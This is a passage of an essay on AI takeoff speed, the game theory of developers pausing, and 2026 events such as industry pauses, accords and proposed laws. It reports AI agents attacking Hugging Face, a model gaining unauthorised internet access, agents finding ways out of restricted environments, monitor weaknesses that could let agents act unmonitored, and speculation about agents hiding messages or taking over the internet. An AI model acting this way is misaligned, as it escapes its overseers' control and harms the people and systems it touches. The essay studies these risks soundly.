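There could still be some warning. Kokotajlo would rather judge how slow a takeoff is by what happens before the point of no return, including whether smaller failures come first, how worried people are, and how many projects share in the progress. He also thought the share prices of AI companies were a much better signal than world output, though still not a great one.

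### What it costs to be careful

An AI developer may not pause, even after a clear warning, if its rivals carry on. Suppose two developers each earn 100 if neither pauses. A developer that pauses alone loses 20 to its rival, but if both pause, each loses only 2. Each developer that carries on adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each of them 100. The table shows one developer's expected payoff.

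| | Rival carries on | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer carries on | 90 | 115 |
| Developer pauses | 75 | 98 |

Each developer does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and end up with 90, when they could have had 98 if both had paused. A developer in this position might sincerely ask for a law that forces everyone to pause and still refuse to pause alone.

A slow takeoff could make the problem worse by attracting more competitors, since AI would be obviously profitable for years before it became dangerous. If the same total risk were split evenly among ten developers, one that paused alone would remove only a tenth of it. Safety work might also be harder to fund in a bigger company. The founders of a small laboratory might agree to spend 10% of their budget on it, but managers at a trillion-dollar company might resist, since they probably got their jobs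 partly by protecting budgets of that size.

But a slow takeoff could also make pausing more worthwhile for developers. It would give people more evidence, and if they learned that each developer added 25 percentage points to the risk instead of 5, each would do better by pausing even if its rival carried on. Years of growth would also make shareholders richer, so an extra dollar would matter less to them and an accident that might kill them would matter more. In this example, valuing the accident at 500 instead of 100 has the same effect as raising the risk to 25 points. A slow takeoff also gives one developer time to build a large lead. If its customers had nowhere else to go, it might lose only 3 by pausing alone, less than the 5 it would save in expected damage.

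The lead is the least comforting of these, because a developer far enough ahead to be careful may also be able to dominate everyone else. The evidence helps only if it arrives before the point of no return.

How far a pause sets a developer back also depends on how fast the field is moving. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, a developer that stopped completely for six weeks would let an equal rival get about 13% ahead. If efficiency doubled every month, the rival would end up 2.6 times as efficient. Pausing would therefore set a developer back most during the fastest part of a takeoff, unless AI also sped up safety research enough that a much shorter pause would suffice.

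### Incidents and pauses in 2026

AI had barely affected world output by 2026, but small failures were already happening, much as the hopeful argument predicts. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access that the company hadn't meant to give it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

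These failures did lead developers to slow down. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company's explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a further model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

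The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of agents search for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found several, which OpenAI says it has fixed. OpenAI therefore learned quickly from a small failure. But at the rate above, losing 11 days of progress would put a rival only about 3% ahead, so the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a large loss. It probably lost more by shelving a finished model.

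Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February. Semafor reported that it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is almost exactly the behaviour that the example of the two developers predicts. A promise that applies only to a company with a lead also gives little protection when the race is close, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

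Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models, and that Amodei said it would extend the training delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

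This is better evidence for the hopeful side than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic acted before an accident forced it to. It also slightly supports the argument about shareholders. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and its new owners didn't prevent a costly delay 11 days later. But smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had announced two new models on 9 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them as it dropped its earlier promise.

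Amodei argues that what he calls a "race to the top" could make companies careful without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Caution would then be less of a competitive disadvantage, because a careful company would attract better staff. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The method also rewards only caution that recruits can see and like. Good engineers might join a company because of its published safety policy but leave if it went a year without a new model.

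### Attempts to slow down together

Many people building AI describe their situation much like that of the two developers in the example. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown but did not call for one to begin.

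By September, their employers were going further. On a single Saturday, the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 29 September, leading companies put their promises of safety teams and outside auditors into a voluntary accord at the White House. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles to anything stronger. At the start of December, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

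Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Rivals who agree to release products more slowly can look like a cartel, even if they have a good reason.

In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that binds every leading developer. The law would let regulators block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait.

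The waiting period is fairly clever because it acts directly on the loop in which AI improves AI. With a 90-day wait, at most about four generations of models a year could each help build the next, however fast AI research became. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26, which would barely restrict the loop. Even with the longer wait, developers could keep using older models to build new ones, so it would slow the loop without stopping other progress.

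OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI can become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is hard to dispute and fairly easy to compare, but it could miss important changes. Training agents to work in teams might make them much more dangerous without making any of them better at predicting text, so other tests would have to count too.

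OpenAI also said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. According to a statement quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, shared standards would avoid putting more careful companies "at a competitive disadvantage". Companies have an interest in saying this, since it presents their caution as a sacrifice and asks their rivals to make the same one. But they would also say it if it were true, and the pauses give some reason to believe them.

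David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large developers can easily absorb its fixed costs, while companies making small custom models can't. This is a serious concern in an industry where high fixed costs may already leave room for only a few sellers. Amodei's proposal partly addresses it by applying only to companies at the frontier.

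But open models trail the leading developers by about four months, so exempt companies might catch up if those developers all stopped for longer than that. The law would then have to cover those companies too or lose much of its effect. A long pause also requires other countries to cooperate. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

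### Warnings from more capable systems

The incidents of 2026 were useful warnings partly because people found out about them. Investigators could read the messages OpenAI's agents had exchanged, and the damage was small enough that people could still respond. A more capable group of agents with the same faults might hide its messages or wait for a better opportunity. People's success in correcting visible failures is therefore weak evidence that they could correct failures an AI is trying to conceal.

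The evidence on how well people can monitor these systems is mixed. OpenAI said its tests after the September incident found no way onto the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. But in October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

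Despite the quick repairs, Axios reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly aligned as those in the July attack could be capable of taking over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs a company that sells AI, and his estimate is a guess about a system that nobody had built. But if it's roughly right, the danger could arrive between March and September 2027. After the July attack, OpenAI took about five weeks to announce its first slowdown, and American legislators had passed nothing after more than four months.
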